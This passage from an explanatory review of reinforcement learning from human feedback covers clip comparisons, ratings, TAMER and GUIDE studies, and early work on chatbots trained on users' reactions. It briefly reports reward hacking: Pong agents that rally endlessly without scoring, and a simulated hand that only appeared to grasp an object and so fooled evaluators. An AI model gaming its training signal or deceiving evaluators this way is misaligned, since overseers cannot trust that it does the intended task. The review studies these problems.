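Suppose each clip has three steps. The model predicts rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the first clip, for a total of 1, and 0.1, 0 and −0.1 for the second, for a total of 0. Since e¹ is about 2.72 and e⁰ is 1, the predicted probability that a person chooses the first clip is 2.72 / 3.72, or 73 percent. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. If she chooses the first clip, this penalty is 0.31 and the model changes little. If she chooses the second, the penalty is 1.31 and the model changes more, raising its predicted rewards for the second clip and lowering them for the first. The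 researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which would reduce the 73 percent to 71.

The person chooses the better clip but never indicates which moment made it better. If she keeps choosing clips with clean landings, the model gradually learns to reward clean landings. The exact timing of her key presses therefore doesn't matter, whereas TAMER had to estimate which of the car's last few actions each press referred to.

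Comparing clips of equal length can't reveal whether an ordinary step is worth more or less than nothing. If the model added 1 to its prediction for every step, both totals in the example would rise by 3 and the probability would still be 73 percent. In a task that ends, the value of an ordinary step can decide whether the agent hurries to the goal or puts it off, as VI-TAMER's robots did when they avoided the water. Christiano and colleagues removed the endings because an ending can give away what the task is. Their simulated robots carried on after a fall, and Atari games restarted after a loss without any signal to the agent. This also meant that the agent had no ending to avoid.

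### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

The first experiments used tasks that already had a coded reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. For comparison, they trained agents on synthetic feedback from a program that always chose the clip with the higher coded reward.

In eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop to the right, 700 human comparisons were enough for the agents to do nearly as well as agents that learned from the coded reward. Contractors averaged three to five seconds per answer, so 700 answers would take between 35 minutes and an hour. Depending on the task, a human answer was anywhere from half as useful to just as useful as one generated by a program. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, where people did better than the program. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips in which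 the robot stood upright, and this guided the agent better than a similar bonus in the coded reward.

The Atari games were harder. The agents learned from screen images, with the score blacked out, and received 5,500 human comparisons per game. They improved substantially at most of the seven games but often fell short of agents trained on the real score. Human feedback usually worked about as well as the same number of synthetic answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer synthetic answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have done worse because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other, or worked at uneven rates, which concentrated their answers on a few stages of the agent's learning. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short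 clips of the game are confusing. Each human result comes from a single training run, so small differences from the synthetic results may be due to chance.

Agents trained on human feedback did better than those trained on the coded reward in Enduro, a racing game in which the score depends on passing other cars. An agent that starts by acting at random rarely passes any, so it has little to learn from. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, so the agent could learn from their choices before it managed to pass one. This result is relevant to Knox and Stone's untested fourth claim, that agents with trainers can master tasks too complex for agents that learn on their own, but doesn't confirm it, because another algorithm had learned Enduro about as well from the score alone.

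The researchers then turned to behaviours that had no coded reward. In less than an hour, they used 900 comparisons to train the one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. They used 800 comparisons, also in under an hour, to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg. An Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it. The evidence that all three succeeded is video of the agents.

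These results are stronger evidence than TAMER's that agents can learn without a coded evaluation function, because the agent learned to backflip without using a formula for a good backflip. In the Atari games, the networks also needed no hand-made features, so an engineer no longer had to decide in advance which aspects of the screen a person might care about.

### Less attention, but not less practice

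Learning most of the original tasks took fifteen minutes to five hours of human time according to Christiano and colleagues' introduction, or thirty minutes to five hours according to their description of the experiments. Most of that range is longer than a TAMER session in Tetris, and it is short only compared with how much the agents practised.

Each Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, which is about 926 hours of play, or 39 days, at 15 steps per second. The contractors saw 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which makes 275,000 steps, or about half a percent of the total. A reward model trained on these few hours of human judgement supplied the rewards for the rest.

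TAMER reduced the experience an agent needed. Its Tetris agents reached their early peak after at most about 650 placements, though a person watched every one. Agents trained from comparisons needed about as much experience as in ordinary reinforcement learning, or more, except in a few cases such as Enduro. Even the Enduro agent that learned to stay level with other cars needed 4 million frames, at least 18 hours of play. The backflip therefore doesn't support Knox and Stone's claim that human training reduces the experience an agent needs.

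In a simulation this is usually a good trade. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of computing for one Atari agent cost about $25 in 2017, while 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Since these costs were already similar, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons much further. But a physical robot would have to operate for all 39 days.

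The person also has to keep comparing clips throughout training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning, the reward model had no examples of what the agent did later and captured only part of the task. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. New comparisons let people mark down such behaviour when it appears.

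The engineers found that longer clips gave more information per answer but less per second of video, and they looked for the shortest length at which people didn't spend most of their time working out what was going on. They trained several reward models and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most, though in some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. They also removed the robots' penalty for using too much force, because people can't see force in a video. Any method that relies on clips has this limit. In a related experiment, evaluators approved of a simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

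### Whose idea of a good clip?

The contractors were unfamiliar with the tasks and the algorithm, so in that sense the method worked with lay trainers. But one of the authors gave the feedback for two of the eight robot tasks because time was short, and the authors trained the backflip and the other new behaviours themselves. They don't report how many contractors took part.

The contractors also received detailed instructions. For the hopping robot, they had to judge clips first by whether its centre moved to the right, and then by its height if the clips were tied. For Atari, they had to play the game for five minutes and then follow a list of good and bad events, such as shooting enemy ships and getting shot. Like TAMER's trainers, they applied a standard that the researchers had set. The experiments show that people with no technical knowledge of the agent can apply such a standard quickly,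 but they do not show that people can use comparisons to teach a behaviour they have thought of themselves.

Later research did little to fill this gap. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 45 studies of learning from preferences published between 2012 and 2024. By their count, fewer than half had tested their algorithms on people other than the authors. The true share may be exactly half, because the review lists one paper twice, once as tested on outsiders and once as not. Of the studies that had tested on outsiders, only 41 percent, or about nine, included non-experts, and none gave enough information about who the participants were. Where the number of participants is known, it ranges from 4 to 143, with a median of 19.

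The review leaves out work on language models, purely theoretical papers and papers that had appeared only as preprints. It therefore describes research on robots and games, where a program can easily replace a person giving feedback because the task already has a coded reward. The program's feedback isn't affected by fatigue, and it matches the measure of success by construction.

Muslimani and Taylor also ran a study with 16 people. Their method first trains the reward model on clips of random behaviour labelled as bad, before asking people for any feedback. Participants compared clips of a pole that the agent had to swing up and balance, giving 40 or 48 answers for each algorithm tested. The new method did better than an existing one on at least one measure in both versions of the task. Sessions lasted between an hour and an hour and a half, including instructions and practice. At the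 contractors' speed of three to five seconds per answer, the answers alone would have taken less than ten minutes. The agent trained for about 300,000 steps.

Twelve of the 16 participants worked in artificial intelligence or machine learning, and only three came from outside computer science. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant difference between the groups and consider this encouraging for non-expert users, but a test with so few people was very unlikely to detect one. In the simpler version of the task, agents trained by people from outside computer science scored 328 on average, compared with 642 for the others, and this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.23). In the other version, agents trained by people from outside computer science did slightly better.

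### Eight people rate single clips

Choosing one of two clips conveys very little information. If both clips are terrible, the person can call a tie but can't say that both are bad. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) kept much of the 2017 set-up but asked people to rate one clip at a time, for example as good or bad. Christiano and colleagues had preferred comparisons because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent numerical scores.

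In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) proposed R4, a method that uses only the order of the ratings. It takes one clip from each rating category, ranks them by total predicted reward, and penalises the mean squared difference between the clips' ranks and their ratings. If the model ranks a clip rated "good" correctly but swaps the ones rated "okay" and "bad", two clips are off by one place and the error is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.67. Because the spacing between categories doesn't matter, people can choose their own scale and add a category when they see a clip worse than any before.

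Eight people tested R4 in sessions of about an hour. They rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping forward, or both. Their scales had four to twelve categories, and they often gave different ratings to clips with almost the same coded reward. From 100 ratings per person for each task, R4 still learned reward functions that produced better agents than the earlier rating method did. Its hopping agents averaged 1,410 points, compared with 724 for the earlier method. In the arm task, human ratings worked almost as well as simulated ones.

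Participants didn't find the task demanding. They rated the workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, although the first three never received the questionnaire. Seven of the eight came from computing or artificial intelligence, so this is weak evidence about lay trainers. Kharyal and colleagues also told participants which behaviours were better, including whether reaching the target several times is better than reaching it once.

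The clips came from agents that had already trained on the coded reward, so they included skilled behaviour as well as failures. Someone who wants to teach a new behaviour lacks this advantage because they have no such agent to film. In the 2017 method, the learning agent produced better clips as people gave feedback, which is why it could progress from random twitching to a backflip.

### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

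The contractors were instructed to judge only events they saw in the clip. This matches the formula, which adds up the rewards within each clip and does not count the situation the agent is in at the end. But people may naturally judge clips differently.

Suppose a delivery van is ten moves from its destination and loses 1 point per move. In one clip, it makes three moves towards the destination and scores −3. In the other, it makes three moves away, picks up a coin worth 1 point, and scores −2. The second clip has the higher summed reward, but it leaves the van 13 moves from its destination instead of seven. Six extra moves for one coin is a net loss of 5 points, which researchers call regret. The regret of an action is its advantage under the best possible policy with the sign reversed, so a perfect action has a regret of zero.

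*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared the regret and summed-reward models using real people's choices. At every amount of data tested, the regret model led to agents that did as well as or better than those from the summed-reward model. In the first part of the data, the regret model scored 0.999 and the summed-reward model scored −12.7, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 1.

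Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people answer rather than change the formula. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Participants learned the rules and scoring of a delivery game like the one above, then compared short clips. The researchers tried to steer some of them towards summed reward and others towards regret, and left a control group alone. To steer people, they displayed each clip's score, taught people to calculate it, or just changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or about better decision-making.

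| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the score of each clip | 39 to 43 | significant | significant |
| Taught people to calculate the score | 10 | significant | significant |
| Taught them in one game, tested them in another | 10 | significant | none |
| Reworded the question | 9 | significant but small | not significant |

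Showing people the score requires a coded reward, so it can't help in practice. Training people worked well within one game. In a new game, people trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on summed reward, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired them. The untrained control group's choices were also already closer to regret, which left less room for improvement.

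Answers that fit the model better usually led to better learned rewards. People taught to judge by summed reward did so more consistently than the control group, but the model learned less from their answers. The researchers attribute this to the limits of what comparisons of summed reward can reveal. These limits include the undetermined constant described earlier, which matters in a game that ends at the destination. People who judged decisions instead of points may have supplied information that the formula could not represent.

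The researchers excluded anyone who scored too low on a comprehension test, or who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep, the worst outcome in the game, to one in which it didn't. This removed 19 of 49 people in the main teaching experiment and 33 of 60 in the experiment on wording. In the main experiment, only one of the 11 people taught about regret was excluded, compared with nine of 19 in each of the other two groups, perhaps because working out regret forces people to understand the game. A company that collects comparisons from the public without such checks would train its agent partly on the answers of people who misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention.

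## Deep TAMER and GUIDE: live feedback to agents that learn from images

People could teach an agent an Atari game from the screen by comparing clips, but each agent had to play for about 39 days. Deep TAMER, introduced in 2017, learned an Atari game from the screen in fifteen minutes while a trainer watched and gave feedback. Like TAMER, it predicts the trainer's judgement of each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classes TAMER and Deep TAMER as reward replacement, because predicted approval replaces a coded reward. GUIDE, introduced in 2024, instead adds a trainer's ratings to a coded reward.

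### Learning from pixels with a thousand signals

TAMER's Tetris agent relied on features engineers had chosen. Deep TAMER's agent received the two most recent images of the game, each 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers in total. A weighted sum of these numbers is of little use, because the brightness of one pixel doesn't show whether the ball is heading for the pins. A neural network can pick out patterns across many pixels, but it usually needs far more examples than the roughly 1,000 signals a trainer gives in fifteen minutes.

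Deep TAMER therefore does much of the visual learning before the trainer arrives. It uses an autoencoder, a network with two halves. The encoder compresses the 51,200 numbers into 100, and the decoder tries to rebuild the images from those 100. If the 100 numbers leave out the ball's position, the decoder draws the ball in the wrong place, and training corrects the encoder. The images come from an agent that plays at random, so this stage needs no human feedback. Afterwards, Deep TAMER keeps the encoder fixed and no longer needs the decoder.

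The trainer then had only a small network to teach. The network takes the 100 numbers, passes them through two layers of 16 units each, and predicts the trainer's feedback for each of the game's four actions. Its connections have about 2,000 adjustable values, few enough to train with 1,000 signals.

The agent also used each signal many times. It stored every signal with the actions it might refer to, which were those from 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier. It updated the network as soon as a new signal arrived, and also every ten steps, using a random batch from this store. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 steps, so the agent made around 14 updates per 100 steps instead of the four it would have made from new signals alone.

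Both shortcuts have limits. An encoder trained on random play may poorly represent situations that only a skilled player reaches. That matters little in Bowling, where the lane always looks much the same, but it could matter in a game with many levels. The agent also never deleted old feedback, so praise from the first minute still affected it in the fifteenth. If trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, as the dog experiments suggest, the stored feedback mixes judgements made by different standards.

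### Nine people teach an agent to bowl

In Atari Bowling, the player moves a bowler up or down, releases the ball, and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents. Each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes while an experimenter answered questions, and then trained a new agent for fifteen minutes. Five people followed the same procedure with the original TAMER, which learned from the same images with a weighted sum.

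After seven minutes of training, the Deep TAMER agents' average score was higher than their trainers' own average. After fifteen minutes, or about 18,000 steps at roughly 20 steps per second, it was higher than the published score of a professional game tester. All nine agents at least matched their trainers, and six did better. The original TAMER didn't learn a useful policy. Neither did Double DQN or A3C, two leading autonomous learners of the time, even after 50 to 100 million steps.

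These results are good evidence for the comparison between a trainer and a sports coach. A person can see that a ball has missed the pins without having the timing to hit them. The trainers had played only two games, so their own scores were easy to beat, but the tester's score was not.

The failure of the autonomous learners also bears on Knox and Stone's fourth claim, that agents with trainers can master tasks too complex for agents that learn on their own. Deep TAMER's developers thought these learners probably failed because the game gives points so rarely. But the difficulty depended partly on how researchers had set up the task. The learners had to choose an action many times a second and got no points until the ball reached the pins. In the version of Bowling used to test GUIDE, the agent chooses three numbers for each ball: where to release it, how far it rolls before curving, and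 which way it curves. An autonomous learner did about as well on this version as agents with human trainers.

### A rating at every step

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested live feedback on harder games and with more people. They recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the tasks or the algorithm and paid them $20 each. The games were Bowling and two maze games. In Find Treasure, the agent has fifteen seconds to reach a chest and sees a map from above that fills in as it explores. In Hide-and-Seek, it has fifteen seconds to catch a character that runs away when the agent comes near. The agent chooses where to go next, and ordinary planning software steers it there.

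Trainers moved the mouse over a window, and the cursor's position gave the agent a rating from −1 to 1 about twice a second. They could show mild or strong approval, and they didn't have to decide when to click. But a trainer who rests her hand is still giving a rating, so unlike TAMER's trainers, she can't withhold feedback when she has no opinion. *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets*, from Duke University's Pratt School of Engineering, reports that the team hopes to add language, facial expressions and gestures.

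People also take time to react, so GUIDE applies each rating to what the agent did a fixed time earlier, two seconds in Bowling and one second in the mazes. The researchers chose these delays after trying the system themselves and used the same values for all 50 trainers.

At each step, the agent receives

reward = the trainer's rating + the environment reward

GUIDE learns from this sum with DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. It therefore still needs a coded reward. In Bowling, this is the number of pins that fall. In the mazes, it is 10 for reaching the target and −1 for every step. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates a similar sum, in which a constant weights a learned human reward relative to the coded one.

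Like the robots that circled in the water maze, GUIDE's agents add up a person's approval over time, with a discount factor of 0.99. But GUIDE's coded reward also takes away 1 point per step. The trainer can give at most 1 point back, so an agent can't gain points by wandering, even if it is praised constantly. If the trainer's ratings average 0.5, an agent that finds the treasure in eight steps, which earns it 10 points, collects 8 × (0.5 − 1) + 10 = 6 points before discounting, while one that wanders for all 30 steps of an episode gets −15. This protection requires an engineer to define the goal in advance.

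### Bowling and the mazes

The researchers compared GUIDE with autonomous agents and with a modified version of Deep TAMER. The original Deep TAMER picks the best action from a short list, but these agents could choose any point on a map, so the modified version trains a second network to find the action with the highest predicted feedback.

| Agent | Human feedback | Coded reward | Counts future rewards |
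|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | none | goal and time, or pins | yes |
| Continuous Deep TAMER | positive or negative | none | no |
| GUIDE | a rating at every step | goal and time, or pins | yes |
| DDPG with engineered reward | none | goal and time, plus hints (mazes only) | yes |

The last agent received frequent engineered rewards, for exploring while the target was out of sight and for being close to it once it was visible. Zhang and colleagues regarded this agent's performance as an upper bound for GUIDE, because a program gives such rewards without delays or mistakes.

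In Bowling, all the methods performed similarly, with GUIDE slightly ahead of DDPG. In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than DDPG's and up to 50 points higher than continuous Deep TAMER's. GUIDE also reached DDPG's level in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, the researchers report, GUIDE led continuous Deep TAMER by up to 40 points and DDPG by a large margin. The agents trained by people did not match those trained on the engineered reward, although the best trainers' agents came closer.

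They tested each saved agent on 100 maze episodes it had not seen in training, but on only one game of Bowling, so small differences in Bowling mean little.

The lead over DDPG is good evidence that untrained people can speed up learning when the coded reward is rare. Trainers may have done this partly by encouraging agents to explore. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE's agents uncovered the maze in Find Treasure faster than DDPG's did, though DDPG's caught up later in training. The comparison used only the 15 trainers who did best on a set of cognitive tests, so the average trainer's effect on exploration may have been smaller.

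GUIDE's lead over continuous Deep TAMER is harder to interpret. GUIDE had more detailed feedback, but it also had a coded reward and took future rewards into account, so we can't tell how much the mouse feedback helped. A comparison with an agent that received positive and negative clicks plus the same coded reward would have been more informative.

*CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) describes the software platform behind these experiments and reports better results for continuous Deep TAMER. In a study with 50 people, continuous Deep TAMER learned Find Treasure faster than the autonomous agents but only matched them in Hide-and-Seek. With the 15 trainers who had the highest cognitive scores, it beat the autonomous agents in Bowling by an average of 10 points. Its weakness in GUIDE may therefore be mainly in Hide-and-Seek, where the target moves.

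People probably trained the Bowling agents for five minutes, although the sources differ. GUIDE's paper reports ten minutes of feedback without distinguishing between games. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which reuses the recordings, reports five minutes for Bowling and ten for each maze game. The CREW study used the same split, and its autonomous agents made 600 updates in Bowling and 1,200 in each maze, which fits sessions of five and ten minutes.

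In a ten-minute maze session, GUIDE's agent received about 1,200 ratings, one per decision. That is far less experience than the 50 million steps of the clip-trained Atari agents. But GUIDE's agents also had planning software to find the route to each chosen point and a coded reward to identify the goal, which the Atari agents lacked.

### Who trains well?

Before training the agents, the 50 participants took six short tests. They had to line up a ball with a target by eye, click when the screen changed colour, and predict where a moving ball would go. They also had to rotate shapes in their heads, fit shapes together, and recognise a maze from a video of an agent moving through it.

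The 15 people with the highest overall test scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. Across all participants, the link between test rank and agent performance was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but its strength is unclear because the paper prints a correlation coefficient outside the possible range. At least the tests came before the training, so the top 15 were not chosen by how well their agents performed, unlike the five best and five worst trainers in the Mountain Car comparison.

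Scores on the mental rotation and shape-fitting tests predicted performance best. These links are plausible for games played on a map, but six tests and three games make 18 pairs, and about one would look significant by chance. The CREW study linked the same two tests and the ball-prediction test to results in Find Treasure, but drew no general conclusion from this early evidence. The links might also arise because people who play many computer games or concentrate better do well at both the tests and the training.

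Trainers who reacted faster tended to get better results in Hide-and-Seek. This may be partly because GUIDE assumes that everyone takes one second to respond in the mazes. If a trainer takes 1.5 seconds and the agent makes two decisions per second, GUIDE applies her ratings to the decision after the one she meant, even if her judgement is good. Knox and colleagues had suggested measuring each trainer's reaction time, which would help distinguish slow responses from poor judgement.

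GUIDE shows that a group of untrained people can help agents learn on average, which is stronger evidence that lay users can teach agents than four non-technical trainers per task could provide. In the mazes, more trainers got their agents to the higher levels of performance with GUIDE than with continuous Deep TAMER, while in Bowling the numbers were close.

The researchers chose the goals for all the trainers. In the CREW study, for instance, they told people to guide the agent to the treasure as quickly as possible. Like TAMER's experiments, these studies don't show whether people could teach a different behaviour they preferred.

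### When the trainer leaves

Few people would want to rate an agent twice a second for long, so GUIDE trains another network to predict the trainer's ratings from what the agent saw and did. This network learns during the session, and GUIDE sets aside one in five runs to check that it isn't just memorising the data. When the trainer leaves, the network's predictions replace her ratings and the agent practises for another ten minutes, much as the backflip agent did with its reward model.

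Zhang and colleagues evaluated the simulator by displaying its predictions for runs it had not been trained on, and judged that they made sense. They did not measure how much the simulator contributed to the agents' scores. They could have done so by comparing those agents with one that also received ten minutes of human feedback but then continued with the coded reward alone.

A simulator also can't detect new kinds of mistakes, which is how some Pong agents ended up in endless rallies. GUIDE has some protection against this because reaching the target still earns points, but its simulator learned from ten minutes of early behaviour, so it can only extrapolate the trainer's ratings to what the agent learns later.

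### Turning ratings into comparisons

*Pref-GUIDE* suggests that the simulator was also learning from contradictory ratings. A trainer might at first give exploration a high rating because she is pleased that the agent explores at all. A few minutes later, she might expect it to head for the treasure and give the same exploration a low rating.

For evidence, they used an image-recognition network to find nearly identical behaviour that had received very different ratings. Fatigue, inattention or a late mouse movement could also explain the differences, and two stretches of play that look alike can deserve different ratings if they lead to different outcomes.

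Suppose a trainer gives these ratings during one session:

| Time | What the agent does | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 2 | stands still | 0.2 |
| Minute 2 | explores | 0.6 |
| Minute 8 | explores | −0.3 |
| Minute 8 | heads for the treasure | 0.5 |

GUIDE's simulator predicts the ratings themselves. The best single prediction for exploring is the average of 0.6 and −0.3, which is 0.15. That is lower than the 0.2 for standing still, although the trainer preferred exploring when she saw the two close together. Comparing only ratings from the same minute avoids this problem, because those comparisons rank exploring above standing still and heading for the treasure above exploring.

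*Pref-GUIDE* does this with windows of ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds. Ten ratings make 45 pairs, and in each pair the behaviour with the higher rating counts as preferred. If the ratings differ by less than 5 percent of the scale's full range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1), the pair counts as a tie. The window then moves along the session. The reward model learns from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, as if someone had compared video clips.

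The 45 comparisons all come from the same ten ratings, so they add no new judgements. The method keeps the order within a window but discards how good the whole window was. If the agent does equally badly for five seconds, nearly all the comparisons are ties and the model doesn't learn that the behaviour was bad. The researchers assume that a trainer's sense of better and worse is more stable than her use of the scale. Their tests support this, because performance dropped when they removed either the window or the rule for ties.

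For these tests, the researchers reused the 50 trainers' recorded ratings and the agents as they were when the trainers left. They changed only the reward model used from that point on. The agents then trained for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze game.

With feedback from the 15 trainers who had the highest cognitive scores, the new method did better than GUIDE in all three games. With feedback from all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse in Find Treasure. Converting ratings into comparisons can correct for changes in how a trainer uses the rating scale, but it can't help much if the trainer wasn't paying attention.

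### Fifty votes on every comparison

A second version, *Pref-GUIDE* Voting, reduces the effect of individual errors by combining the trainers' feedback. It trains a separate reward model for each of the 50 people. Each model then compares pairs of behaviour from everyone's sessions, and the models' votes become the labels for a final reward model. The labels reflect the size of the majority, so a vote of 26 to 24 counts as much weaker evidence than a unanimous one.

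Agents trained with the votes performed best with either group of trainers. In both maze games, they also did better than agents trained on the engineered reward, which GUIDE had treated as an upper bound, so that reward's hints about exploration and distance were evidently not the best possible. This supports learning without a hand-written formula for good behaviour, although the agents had also trained on the coded reward for reaching the goal while people were rating them.

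However, the votes came from 50 people who had each rated the agent for ten minutes, a total of more than eight hours for each maze game. Once the reward model exists, other agents can use it without more human time, but the result doesn't show that one lay trainer can outperform an engineer in ten minutes.

Simply pooling all the ratings worked better in Bowling but not in the mazes, probably because trainers disagreed about similar behaviour, so the pooled labels contradicted each other. Recording only the winning side of each vote also worked less well than recording the size of the majority.

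The 15 people with the lowest scores on the cognitive tests made up 30 percent of the group, and their models cast between 29 and 30 percent of the winning votes in each game. Their models therefore agreed with the majority about as often as the others did. This suggests that people with low scores may have had much the same idea of good behaviour as everyone else, but rated it less precisely or responded more slowly. The votes aren't enough to confirm this, because models trained on noisy ratings may have learned only the preferences that nearly everyone shares.

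Majority voting makes sense when everyone wants the agent to find the treasure, but less so when people want different things. If Cobot had learned by majority vote, it might have treated User M's love of roll calls as a mistake. A household robot trained this way would likewise fail to learn much of what Knox and Stone hoped lay users could teach it.

Weighting trainers by how reliable they seem has the same problem. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodgríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built on a method called Advise, which treats feedback as a claim that an action is right or wrong. If a trainer is correct with probability C, and has called an action right Δ more times than wrong, the method multiplies the action's weight by

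(C / (1 − C))^Δ

Two approvals from someone who is right 80 percent of the time multiply the weight by 4² = 16. Approvals from someone who guesses don't change the weight, because C is 0.5. Two approvals from someone who is right 20 percent of the time divide the weight by 16, so the agent learns to do the opposite of what that person recommends.

Advise requires a value for C in advance. Erskine and colleagues estimate it for each trainer during learning, partly from how well the trainers agree. Their agent also requests feedback only on the actions it is least sure about, which sped up learning in most of their preliminary tests. Like GUIDE, it keeps the coded reward. But all the trainers were simulated, and each question had a correct answer. With real people, such an agent might rate someone with unusual taste as unreliable.

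### How many people have tried it?

According to Zhang and colleagues, most earlier studies of live feedback involved fewer than ten people, often including the designers. They describe GUIDE's 50 participants as the largest sample in related work, and *Pref-GUIDE* makes a similar claim for the whole field. However, Knox and Stone had already analysed 107 trainers in their continuing maze in 2013. GUIDE's sample is large for agents that learn from images, and more informative than the nine people who trained Deep TAMER on Bowling, but studies in the field have not grown steadily larger.

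Live studies are slow to run because each trainer has to be present while an agent learns. The CREW software runs sessions in parallel, which let its developers test 50 people within a week. Many researchers still use programs in place of trainers. Schiavi and colleagues say human annotators would have been impractical for the number of runs they needed. Kharyal and colleagues, whose own study had only eight participants, warn that a method tested only on simulated feedback may fail when real people give biased or inconsistent feedback.

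Vision-language models, which can interpret images and answer questions about them, are now another substitute for human feedback. They can judge a task from a description, without having to learn from a particular person's ratings as a simulator like GUIDE's does. In *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (2026), such a model provided feedback to agents learning five simulated surgical tasks. The agents succeeded 75.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.3 percent for agents that received only the rare coded reward and 88.6 percent for agents that received feedback from a program with privileged information about the simulation.

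The form of the feedback mattered here too. In a separate comparison, success rose from 76.8 to 84.2 percent when the researchers had GPT-5.4 report the phase of the task and when the agent first reached it, instead of giving a single score. The feedback took 960 requests, each with seven images, and cost about $7.20 in total, compared with the $20 that GUIDE paid each participant. It also doesn't require anyone to watch the agent. However, the comparison covers only tasks with an agreed goal, such as picking up a needle. A surgeon who wants the needle held in a particular way still has to tell the model or show it what she prefers.

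## Chatbots trained on users' reactions: Meta's heart button and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

GUIDE's developers had to recruit and pay their trainers. A company with a popular chatbot has millions of users who react to its replies for free, with hearts, thumbs and complaints. In 2025 Meta published an experiment in training a chatbot to get more hearts, and OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Neither company could have started with an untrained model, because users can approve of good replies only if the model sometimes writes them.

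### Something to approve of

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can produce vastly more replies than the short list of placements a Tetris agent chooses from. A model with random settings would write gibberish, and every user would press thumbs-down.

In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group explained why such feedback teaches an agent almost nothing. If the agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a person has to watch about 1,000 of them before seeing one to praise. The other judgements are all the same, so they don't help the agent tell its attempts apart. If the agent succeeds with probability p, a verdict of success or failure carries at most

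−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5 but only about 0.011 when p is 0.001, so it takes nearly 90 verdicts on the unskilled agent to convey as much as one on the better agent. Comparisons can help, since one failure may be less bad than another, but the group expected progress to stall early anyway. They therefore trained their agents to imitate people first, using about two years' worth of recorded interactions in a virtual playroom, and left human judgement for later improvements.

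Language models get this head start from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how pretraining gives good replies enough probability for later selection to work, which they call coverage. The simplest form of selection is best-of-N sampling, where the model writes N replies and a scoring program keeps the best. If each reply has probability p of being good, the chance that at least one of them is good is

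1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With 100 replies, this chance is 97 percent when p is 3.5 percent and 39 percent when p is 0.5 percent. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. They are more cautious about reinforcement learning, where the role of coverage is less well understood.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of coverage by rewarding models for producing one exact film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5 percent of the time made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5 percent never learned it. Since size might explain the difference, the researchers also changed the starting probability directly. Models learned quickly after extra training on the quotation and failed to learn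 it after training that suppressed it.

The exception was partial credit, where the reward rose as the output got closer to the target. Models trained this way could learn behaviour they had almost never produced before. Trainers shape a dog's behaviour the same way, but users who leave hearts on finished replies aren't deliberately rewarding steps toward a target.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model's existing successful behaviours more likely. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) adds that good coverage at the start may not last, because the model learns from its own replies, which change during training. In either case, a chatbot that improves after a few thousand reactions has already learned from a vast amount of text that its users did not have to judge, so it has not learned from little experience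 as a TAMER agent did.

### One heart per thousand messages

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users can press and hold a message and choose a heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction. They do this for about one message in 1,000, often in conversations about companionship, recommendations or personal writing, and often to end a chat warmly.

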